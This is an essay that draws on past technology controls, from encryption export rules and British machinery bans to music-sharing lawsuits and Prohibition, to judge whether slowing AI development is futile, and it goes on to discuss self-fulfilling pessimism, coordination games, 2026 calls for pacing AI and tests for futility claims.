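Senior intelligence officials had never expected to stop encryption permanently. According to the National Research Council, one of the two main purposes of the controls was "to delay the spread" of strong encryption, and the council's committee concluded that they had done this to some extent. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software such as word processors and browsers. People could download separate encryption programs, but these were less convenient, so fewer people used them. Some were also badly made, including a British product that accepted a single letter as a key.

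The length of the delay depended on the user. A foreign activist could get PGP almost as soon as it came out, and major powers wrote their own codes, so the controls barely affected them. Ordinary users abroad waited longer. By early 1996 Netscape was selling Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, which it couldn't freely sell to the general public overseas until 2000. That suggests a delay of up to four years. However, the National Research Council cautioned that few Americans used encryption then either, so lack of interest explains some of the slow spread.

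This delay weakened the security of the people the controls were supposed to protect. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so Americans often got the weak export version as well. Some software still accepted the weak export keys long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick browsers into using such keys, break them within hours and steal passwords.

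Economic and political pressure, as well as technology, contributed to the retreat. One study projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, and a majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax them. Kehl and colleagues stress that the outcome was not inevitable and that campaigners worked hard for it. Without that campaign, the controls might have lasted a few more years, although the foreign products would have made them less and less useful.

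### British machines and the people who could build them

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods to itself for more than a century. According to a book extract from Grove Atlantic, a 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries, when the main worry was losing ironworkers and watchmakers. As British textile machinery improved later in the century, Parliament also banned the export of textile tools and machines.

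Skilled workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began making textile machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest engineering companies in Europe. There were few reliable textbooks, so a foreign manufacturer's best way to get a new method was to bribe someone who knew it.

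In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop determined craftsmen from leaving the country. The committee was partly predicting how any future law would fare, but mostly judging a century of experience. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year but kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that his employer couldn't legally send there. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, although the officials in charge were very ingenious.

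Customs officers were also too weak to enforce the controls. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, says that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance. Today, by contrast, the post says many foreign companies take great care to obey American export rules because they fear the penalties. The failure of controls in 1820 is therefore weak evidence that a modern government can't control a large machine, and the record of chip controls is a better guide.

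The bans may still have slowed the spread of machinery. Slater built his machines about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the original in England. Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, attributes the timing of such transfers to markets, technical obstacles and deliberate efforts to help or hinder them. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the twenty-year gap the law caused.

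Some critics objected to the harm the ban did rather than questioning its effectiveness. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained that the ban sacrificed the interests of people who made machines to those of people who used them.

Barnett and colleagues use both the encryption controls and the machinery ban as evidence that people can't prevent the development of a very useful technology. But neither government tried to prevent development. British mills used the machines and American companies sold strong encryption at home, while both governments tried to keep the technology from foreigners. The two cases are a good comparison for a rule that lets a company use an AI model but forbids it to share the weights, and a poor one for an agreed pause, in which the country making the rule would also stop.

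### Suing people who shared music

Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. It kept a central list of who had which songs, so record companies could shut it down when they won in court in 2001. Its users moved to services such as Kazaa that had no central list. Eric Garland, whose company BigChampagne measured file-sharing, told the trade publication HITS Daily Double that the number of people sharing files was "undiminished" and only the name had changed.

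In September 2003 the record companies began to sue individuals, starting with 261 people. *Study* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2004) reports that the share of American internet users who told the Pew research project they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year.

Karagiannis, Broido and colleagues disputed that file-sharing had collapsed in *Is P2P dying or just hiding?* They measured traffic on a major internet link in May 2003 and again in January 2004. Many file-sharing programs had started to disguise their traffic, so the researchers looked for identifying patterns inside the data. By their best estimate, file-sharing in both directions used a total of 96.3 megabits a second in May, before the lawsuits, and 96.6 in January, after them. They predicted that file-sharing would probably keep growing, "RIAA behavior notwithstanding" (the RIAA is the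 record companies' trade association).

The later figures mostly support them:

| Event | What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawsuits against individuals, September 2003 | Average number of users worldwide | 3.85 million (August 2003) | 8.87 million (June 2005) |
| Supreme Court ruling against the file-sharing company Grokster, June 2005 | Use of file-sharing networks | | Up 10% after a year |
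| Court-ordered closure of LimeWire, October 2010 | Share of American internet users who got music this way | 12% | 9% |

The worldwide figures come from BigChampagne, as reported by E-Commerce Times. The increase after Grokster comes from Geist (2006), *6,000 Lawsuits Later and P2P Use Still on the Rise*. The last row comes from surveys by the market research firm NPD, reported in *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure*.

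The surveys and the traffic data can both be right about 2003. Occasional users may have quit while committed ones downloaded more, though some people probably lied to pollsters about something that could get them sued. Madden and Rainie, who worked on the Pew surveys, mention the stigma around downloading in *Music and video downloading moves beyond P2P* (2005). They found that 22% of internet users were downloading music by January 2005, up from 18% a year earlier but below the 32% of October 2002. Of those who had stopped downloading music or videos, 28% said the main reason was fear of getting into trouble.

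In Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008), Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the real question was how many people hadn't quit file-sharing although they knew about the lawsuits, not why others had. EFF (2008) counted at least 30,000 people whom the industry had sued, settled with or threatened in five years. If the aim was to end file-sharing, von Lohmann's test is the right one, and the campaign was futile. It seems to have worked for a year or two if the aim was to put off casual users in America.

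The closure of LimeWire reduced file-sharing more than the closure of Napster did. LimeWire's share of American music file-sharers fell from 56% to 32% in one quarter, while file-sharers fell from 12% to 9% of internet users. LimeWire therefore lost about 3.8% of internet users, but file-sharing as a whole lost only 3%, so other services made up for roughly a fifth of LimeWire's loss. This estimate is rough because some people used several services and the figures cover only one quarter.

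One likely reason for the difference is that people now had a legal alternative. Napster closed almost two years before Apple opened its online music store, but by January 2005, 43% of music downloaders had tried a paid service, up from 24% a year before, according to Madden and Rainie. Even before LimeWire closed, the share of Americans using file-sharing for music had fallen from 16% in late 2007 to 12%. The prediction that file-sharing would keep growing was right for several years, then failed in America once buying music was nearly as easy as getting it free through file-sharing.

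### How much Americans drank during Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the making, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. In 1919 Fiorello La Guardia, then a congressman from New York, warned the House that the law enforcing the ban would be almost impossible to enforce and would teach people contempt for law in general.

La Guardia was right about enforcing Prohibition. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive, open violation of the law, with alcohol easy to get in most of the country. Some of the alcohol was poisonous, and the trade made gangsters rich.

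Drinking is harder to measure because illegal sales weren't recorded. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated it from alcohol-related deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to between 60% and 70% within several years. It was about the same just after repeal, and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

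Other estimates of the fall are smaller. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, which makes the standard case against the law, cites the economist Clark Warburton's finding that Americans bought perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. It adds that drinking had been falling since 1910, reached its low point during the depression of 1921 and began rising the next year. On this view, the decline credited to the law had started before it.

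*Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compares death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, across states and years to try to separate the law's effect from other causes. It estimates that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by 10% to 20%. Earlier bans by single states had done very little, perhaps because people could bring in alcohol from neighbouring states. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) finds that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

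Jeffrey Miron worked on three of these four studies and got three rather different answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear why drinking stayed low after repeal. The Depression had left people with less money, and some may have lost the habit during the ban. Still, most of the estimates point to a real reduction, large at first and moderate later, so Prohibition probably wasn't futile as a way to reduce drinking, though it failed to end it.

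Prohibition failed politically because voters came to think that the reduction in drinking wasn't worth the crime, the poisonings and the lost taxes. Those are jeopardy claims, and they would have been just as strong if the law had halved drinking for good. Few politicians saw repeal coming. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the constitutional ban, predicted that efforts to repeal it would be futile. He said it had as much chance of repeal as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The ban was repealed three years later.

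### The conditions under which controls failed

Five conditions recur in these cases, though few of the cases had all of them.

Easy copying weakened the encryption controls more than anything else did. The National Research Council pointed out that a government can control encryption hardware much as it controls other munitions, but that a single copy of a program taken abroad can be used to make any number of perfect copies. Music files were just as easy to copy. A spinning machine was much harder to copy, and the machinery ban lasted for decades.

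Enforcement was also weaker when there were many suppliers. Closing one company achieved little when there were hundreds of encryption products, or when every listener with a hard drive could share songs. During Prohibition, anybody with fruit, sugar and yeast could make alcohol at home.

The activity was usually hard to see. A disk containing encryption software looked like any other disk, and people drank and shared music in private. Heavy machinery was an exception, because customs officers could have found it but failed to stop it.

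Demand was strong in every case, but that alone doesn't make a rule futile. Governments ended the slave trade despite very strong demand.

The last condition, the lack of a good substitute, seems to have mattered most for how long people kept breaking the rules. Music downloaders had a good substitute once they could buy single songs cheaply. Businesses that needed to protect payments over the internet had no substitute for strong encryption, and drinkers under Prohibition had only soft drinks.

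### Training, published models and everyday use

Training a frontier model, sharing a published one, and using AI at work or at home differ on nearly all of these conditions, though people often ask whether AI can be controlled as if it were a single activity. The ratings below are judgments based on how each activity worked in late 2026.

| Condition for failure | Frontier training | Published models | Everyday use |
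|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying | Mostly absent: each developer needs its own chips, though methods spread | Present | Present for open models, absent for models on company servers |
| Many suppliers | Absent: a few companies | Absent before release, present afterwards | Few large services, but anyone can run an open model |
| Hard to see | Partly: large data centres are visible, but their work isn't | Present after release | Visible to the company that runs the service, hidden on a private computer |
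| Strong demand | Present | Present | Present |
| No good substitute | Present for a ban, mostly absent for a testing rule | Partly: closed models can do many of the same jobs | Depends on the use |

Frontier training looks least like the past failures because it depends on hardware, which the National Research Council thought governments could control more easily than software. But the machinery ban is the best warning, because British workers carried the designs abroad in their heads. AI researchers can do the same with training methods, so a limit on training is likely to weaken as those methods spread.

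Published models closely resemble encryption software, since nobody can recall the copies. But convenience mattered for encryption, and it probably matters for AI too. If the popular hosting sites removed a model, many casual users wouldn't bother to look for a copy elsewhere. That would help if the danger came from large numbers of careless people, such as teenagers making fake nude pictures of classmates, but it would do almost nothing to stop one skilled group planning a cyberattack.

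Everyday use falls between the two. A law that forbade people to ask a chatbot for medical advice would probably have the same result as the music lawsuits. It would frighten some people off, and many others would carry on in private. A government would do better to regulate the companies that run the chatbots, since there are few of them and they can see what their customers ask. Some users would then switch to open models on their own computers, as Napster's users switched to Kazaa, so the effect would depend on how good those models were.

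Rules for organisations are even easier to enforce. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has an address, keeps records and can go back to reading the applications itself. Evidence that people ignored Prohibition is therefore almost no guide to whether employers would ignore a law requiring them to audit their screening software.

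## How belief in futility can make itself true

An agreement to slow AI down holds only if enough developers or governments join it, and they are more likely to join if they expect it to hold. If too many stay out because they believe it is futile, it will fail, even if it would have worked had they joined. The claim that the agreement is futile is then self-fulfilling, because people make it true by believing it and acting on it.

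### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton, whose work on simultaneous invention Mechanize cites, named this idea the self-fulfilling prophecy. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that is financially sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton contrasts the rumour with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

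One of his shorter examples resembles an AI race. Two countries believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps to cause it.

Merton was especially worried that whoever spread the rumour could later point to the ruined bank as proof, which he called a "reign of error". His main real example was white trade unionists who excluded black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could find no other jobs, so they broke strikes. In industries where unions later admitted them, black strikebreakers almost disappeared, which suggests that the exclusion had caused the behaviour that seemed to justify it.

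A forecast can also defeat itself by prompting people to prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". The forecast "AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it" could work this way because it gives governments a reason to act, unlike "AI will kill everyone whatever governments do".

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved fail to see this and think their belief simply reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs counts it as a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

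Several futility claims about AI can't make themselves true, because belief doesn't affect the outcome. Nobody can recall published weights or solve the halting problem, whatever people believe. The claims that can fulfil themselves are about what people will do, such as whether rivals will hold back, whether legislators will pass a law, and whether officials will enforce it.

Biggs also found that the evidence for some famous cases is weak. Bank runs in the United States temporarily forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. The same is true of the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based his story. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in. Pessimism probably does less damage where well-informed people can check the facts, which is a reason to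 give the members of an AI agreement a way to inspect one another.

### An agreement that depends on belief

Suppose some developers are considering an agreement to slow down. A developer that joins gains 6 if the agreement holds, because everyone is safer. It loses 4 if the agreement fails, because it has slowed down while others kept going. A developer that stays out gets 0. If a developer thinks the chance of success is *p*, and its own decision is too small to change that chance, joining is worth

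6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

which is more than 0 only if *p* is above 40%. This is an assurance game, a situation in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects enough others to do so, and not otherwise.

If every developer puts the chance at 60%, joining is worth 2, so they all join and the agreement holds. Suppose a respected critic then calls the agreement futile, and the developers lower their estimate to 30%. Joining is now worth −1, so nobody joins and the agreement fails. The critic appears to have been right, though the technology, the inspectors and the developers' real interests were the same in both cases.

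Real developers would differ in confidence, which makes an agreement easier to wreck. If there are ten developers and the agreement needs eight, the critic only has to persuade three. The other seven may have been willing, but anyone looking back will see an agreement that failed for lack of support.

The 40% threshold depends on how much a developer loses if the agreement fails, and negotiators can reduce that loss. The Montreal Protocol, for example, took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. With a similar clause, an AI developer wouldn't have to slow down until enough others had signed. If that cut its loss from a failed agreement from 4 to 1, joining would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above one in seven, or about 14%, so even a developer that believed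 the critic's estimate of 30% would sign.

Deposit insurance works in much the same way. Biggs cites an estimate that in the 1920s, insurance in some American states halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs. Depositors with insurance had less to lose by waiting, even if they believed the rumour. Merton likewise doubted that educational campaigns could do much to break a self-fulfilling belief. However, a clause about signatures doesn't protect a developer from a rival that signs and then cheats, so the agreement would still need inspections.

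### When belief changes nothing

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by staying out, whatever the others do. The table differs from the example in one number. A developer that stays out of a successful agreement now gets 8, because it benefits from the extra safety and also takes customers from the developers that slowed down.

| Choice | If the agreement holds | If the agreement fails |
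|---|---|---|
| Join | 6 | −4 |
| Stay out, assurance game | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out, prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, staying out is better by 2 if the agreement holds and by 4 if it fails, so joining isn't worthwhile whatever one believes the others will do. A critic who calls this agreement futile is right, and saying so doesn't cause it to fail.

A government could still change the incentives. Suppose it fines a developer 5 for staying out of an agreement that holds, which lowers the value of doing so to 3. Joining is then the better choice if the chance of success is above 4/7, or about 57%. The fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where a developer's decision again depends on how likely it thinks the agreement is to succeed.

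It isn't clear whether the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains its headline by saying that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but that a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That is equally true of an assurance game. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped.

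In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, who thinks the leading American companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. The blogger also quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, who says they are not in one, because the situation is so dangerous that a company should stop even if it does so alone, and because each company that stops makes it easier for the next to do so. The blogger doesn't think the situation is quite that dangerous yet, but is much less sure than before.

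A chief executive who expects an uncontrolled AI to kill everybody has nothing to gain by building it while rivals hold back, but one who thinks the danger is small could gain a great deal. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

### Forecasts of death after a brain haemorrhage

Intensive care doctors have measured self-fulfilling pessimism better than anyone in politics has. In an intracerebral haemorrhage, a blood vessel bursts inside the brain. *Doctors and nurses subjective predictions of 6-month outcome* puts deaths within 30 days at 40% to 50%. When doctors think a patient is unlikely to recover, they may advise against resuscitation or recommend ending life support. The patient then usually dies, and the forecast is recorded as correct.

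*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains the difficulty through an imaginary patient, Hans, who is in a coma after his heart stopped. His doctors expect severe brain damage, and his family agrees to end treatment. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out and so be able to learn from the mistake.

An invented example shows how this distorts the evidence. Suppose 100 patients have a certain warning sign on a brain scan, and 20 of them would recover if doctors kept treating them. The doctors believe almost none would, so they end treatment for 90. They keep treating the other ten, who are representative of the whole group, and two recover. The records then show that 98 of the 100 died or stayed severely disabled, so the sign looks 98% accurate when its true accuracy is 80%. The next doctor who consults those records will be even more confident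 about ending treatment. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* notes that this bias typically makes prognostic tests look better than they are.

Measuring how many patients die because of pessimism is harder, since doctors give up soonest on the sickest. In a 2004 study, *Hospital Usage of Early Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Claude Hemphill and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing over 200 Californian hospitals, with more than 8,000 patients in total. If one hospital used early do-not-resuscitate orders 10% more often than another with similar patients, a patient's odds of dying there were 13% higher.

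A British hospital then introduced a standard package of early care. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, report that survival improved markedly afterwards, and that a fall in do-not-resuscitate orders during the first 24 hours statistically accounted for the improvement. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed as well.

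There is also more direct evidence that some early forecasts are wrong. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injuries, describes patients whose doctors delayed ending treatment to allow organ donation, and who then survived and recovered well. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale were doing well six months later.

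But pessimistic forecasts are often right. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* followed patients whose hearts had stopped and who stayed on treatment despite poor signs. None made an unexpected late recovery. Their doctors had usually watched them for at least seven days and combined several tests before making a forecast, so the result doesn't support a guess made on the first day.

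*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* warns doctors about self-fulfilling prophecies and advises them to wait at least the first 48 to 72 hours in intensive care before predicting a patient's outcome, except for patients in the most severe condition.

Policy records have the same gap. If legislators refuse to fund an AI inspectorate because they think inspections can't work, the inspectorate will achieve little, and its record will look like evidence against inspections. If diplomats never draft a treaty, nobody learns whether it would have held. Researchers can at least compare one hospital with another, but they can't compare a world that tries a global agreement with one that doesn't.

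### What climate researchers have found

People have been calling climate policy futile for decades, and psychologists and economists have studied some of the effects. *Discourses of Climate Delay* (Lamb et al., 2020) sorts the usual arguments for doing little into twelve types and groups two of them, "change is impossible" and "doomism", under "surrender". The first is that societies can't reorganise themselves enough to cut emissions, and the second is that it is already too late. They are close to the accelerationist and doom-leaning futility claims about AI, except that accelerationists welcome their conclusion. The paper classifies the arguments but doesn't test whether hearing one makes anybody give up.

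*Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum, 2017) tested whether telling people that their actions are futile changes what they do. Participants read different texts about whether household actions such as turning down the heating affect the climate. Those who read that their actions had no meaningful effect were less inclined to save energy, and in a further experiment they reported using more energy a week later. This is the clearest evidence that a futility message can change behaviour, but it concerns small private habits and relies on people's own reports of their energy use. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty also has many more sources of information than one text.

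*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), the largest experiment on climate messages, compared eleven short messages and exercises with a control group among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy account of the damage from climate change increased people's willingness to share information about it by 12.1%, more than any other message or exercise. Participants were also given a tedious task, finding particular numbers in long tables, and each page they completed paid for a real tree. The gloomy message reduced the effort people put into this task, and none of the eleven increased it. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%.

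The gloomy message doesn't quite test futility, because it told people that the danger was severe, not that action was useless. Hopeful messages had little effect on hard work either. One of the eleven gave examples of successful collective action, and it didn't increase tree planting. The experiment suggests that a single message of any kind has little effect, but it didn't test what happens after people have heard the same message for years.

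Beliefs about other people are closer to the coalition example, and the errors in them are large. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed more than 6,000 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022). Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but the average American guessed that only 37% to 43% did. Peter Andre and colleagues found a similar gap among about 130,000 people in 125 countries in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight climate change, but the average respondent thought that only 43% of people in their country would.

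Such errors seem to affect what people do. In an earlier American experiment, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre and colleagues told some participants how many others were trying to fight global warming, or thought people should. This made them give more to a climate charity and support climate policies more strongly. Some people had evidently held back because they thought they were in a minority.

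### How little research there is on AI

There are few equivalent studies of AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but offers no evidence that it is self-fulfilling. It also describes humanity's passage into a world with powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable". These views are consistent, because powerful AI could be certain to arrive without disaster being certain. But if believing in doom can bring it about, believing that AI is unstoppable may also make AI harder to stop.

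Existing research mostly studies what people say about AI, not how those statements affect anyone. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that each camp can narrow debate by treating the future as settled. They also identify an often overlooked source of futility claims, critics who think AI's harms are so deeply embedded in society that governing it is hopeless. Their description fits MIRI less well, since MIRI wants an off switch and a treaty, and neither makes sense if the outcome is fixed.

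Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite an earlier analysis of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. According to the analysis, such talk can lock countries in, because governments spend money based on it and then need the promised results.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, reached a similar conclusion from a close reading of 31 texts, most published in the year after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that the way enthusiasts and catastrophists talk about time leaves less room for democratic decisions. That is plausible, but a close reading can't show that the texts made any voter or legislator give up. Personal accounts are no better as evidence, since readers of Yudkowsky's 2022 post disagreed about whether it had discouraged them.

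Researchers could easily fill part of this gap by randomly assigning people to read the Mechanize essay, a reply to it, or neither, and counting how many in each group then write to a legislator about AI. They could also adapt the questions from the climate surveys, asking people whether they support limits on AI and how many others they think do.

### What happened in 2026

A lot of people tried to slow AI down in 2026, including many who build it. Few would have tried if futility claims had persuaded nearly everyone.

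The public was worried about AI. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But people can be alarmed and still think that nothing will help.

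The employees' letter is better evidence because it asked for something. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By 2 August, the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

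One signatory, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Sweden relied on common knowledge in 1967 when it moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one night, because every driver knew that all the others had heard the date. Before July, a researcher at Google might have worried privately without knowing how many people at OpenAI felt the same. After the list of signatories came out, researchers at both companies could see who had signed.

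Support was still limited. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff figures, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Of the 1,134 people on an early copy of the list, 267 had signed anonymously, which suggests that some thought signing publicly was risky. The request was also mild, since the letter asked for the means to slow down later and signers did not have to agree that it was time to use them.

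Readers drew opposite lessons from the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more hopeful that people would choose one of the better ways of handling AI, partly because so many employees had signed. One of thezvi's readers thought the letter would fail because the American government doesn't want to share control of a military technology, and compared it to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. Another person thezvi quoted used to think that slowing down was pointless. He still believed that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but he thought AI agents had since sped up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months might now be decisive.

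In early September, the sponsors of what they called the country's three strongest state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate. Their statement calls coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They evidently thought their own laws were worth having but insufficient.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published his essay on 12 September at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later, Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

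In an assurance game, nine hours like these could matter a lot, because each statement gives the other players a reason to expect cooperation. But companies can make such statements while giving up very little. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would make them too, since it would gain if its rivals believed it and slowed down. David Sacks made roughly this point the same night, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic did promise to let outside evaluators in whether or not others followed, and later delayed a training run. Beijing objected to the terms of Amodei's plan.

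The November midterms were also encouraging for people who want oversight. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It judges that strong AI legislation became much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. But AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins for other reasons, so a group that backed more winning Democrats would look successful whatever voters thought about AI.

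Futility claims therefore did not stop people from organising in 2026, but they may still have had some effect. Nobody knows how many more employees would have signed, or what the companies would have agreed to, if fewer people had spent the previous years saying that a slowdown was impossible.

### When hope is the mistake

False hope can also do harm. Suppose the developers in the coalition example believe their agreement has a 60% chance of holding, but the real chance is 20% because a few of them plan to cheat. Each honest developer expects to gain 2 by joining, but loses 2 on average. Each would have done better to listen to the critic. If the honest developers are also the careful ones, everyone else may lose as well, because the careless developers take the lead.

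Hope can also produce false evidence for itself for a while. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days from trading in postal coupons. He never carried out the trade. He paid early investors with the money of later ones, and every payment seemed to prove that the scheme worked. It began with 17 investors in January 1920 and drew about 20,000 in July alone, then collapsed within weeks. An agreement on AI could look successful in a similar way if its members met easy targets for a year or two and then broke it as soon as complying became burdensome.

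Effort can also come too early. In his September essay, Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, anyone who spent 2023 campaigning for an immediate pause might have done more good by preparing for a later one. But the campaign may also have made a slowdown easier to discuss in 2026.

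False hope is now most likely to do harm by leading people to trust voluntary promises and stop asking for laws. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slower pace may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. When the chief executives made their statements, members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session so they could act on AI. If they instead wait a year to see whether the companies slow down by themselves, and the companies don't, they will have lost the year.

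## What evidence would show that a futility judgment is correct

People can lose a workable measure by giving up on it too soon, and lose a year by trusting one that won't work. Those who disagree about a measure can still agree beforehand on what would settle the matter. A futility claim deserves belief if it passes six tests:

1. The claim names its measure, aim, actor and time span.
2. The measure would fail even if everyone expected it to succeed.
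3. The reason for the failure, such as substitution or evasion, leaves traces that somebody can measure.
4. The estimated effect is near zero, with a narrow margin of error.
5. The claim holds against the best-designed version of the measure.
6. The person making the claim gives dated predictions that could turn out false.

A claim that fails some of these may still be true, but nobody yet has good grounds for asserting it.

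### What the tests guard against

Naming the measure, aim, actor and time span in a futility claim stops the claim from changing once results come in. Suppose a critic calls AI audits useless, and in the first year auditors find serious faults in a dozen hiring programs. If the critic then says he meant useless against superintelligence, he is making a different claim, which may be right but which the audits didn't test.

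An agreement can collapse simply because its members expected it to, as in the coalition example. One way to check for this is to ask each party privately what it would do if it were certain that the others would comply. If most would comply too, the obstacle is their beliefs about one another, which negotiators can work on. If several would cheat anyway, the critic is right. Parties that intend to cheat have reason to lie, so the answers need some support from past behaviour.

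If a rule fails because developers move abroad or evade it, there should be evidence that they did. Suppose a licensing law cuts AI training in one country by 100 units of compute a year, and critics say the work has moved abroad. If they are right, training elsewhere should be about 100 units higher than it would have been without the law. An increase of 95 would nearly prove their point, while an increase of 10 would mean that developers mostly stayed and trained less. Signs of evasion at home include chips missing from customs records and a power bill too large for the computing a data centre has declared. A critic who says that evasion is universal but undetectable has no evidence to offer.

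A fair test of a futility judgment uses the best-designed version of the measure, because a bad design can fail for reasons that a better one avoids. If companies hear about inspections a month in advance, the inspectors may catch nobody, but surprise inspections might still work. The better version must be one that somebody could build and run within the stated time. Otherwise a supporter could defend any measure by imagining perfect inspectors.

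Dated predictions make it possible to measure how reliable a critic is. A critic who is 90% sure of each of ten predictions should get about one wrong. If five are wrong, listeners should give less weight to the critic's next prediction. "It won't work in the long run" has no date by which it can be proved wrong, so critics who say it shouldn't get credit for not having been proved wrong yet.

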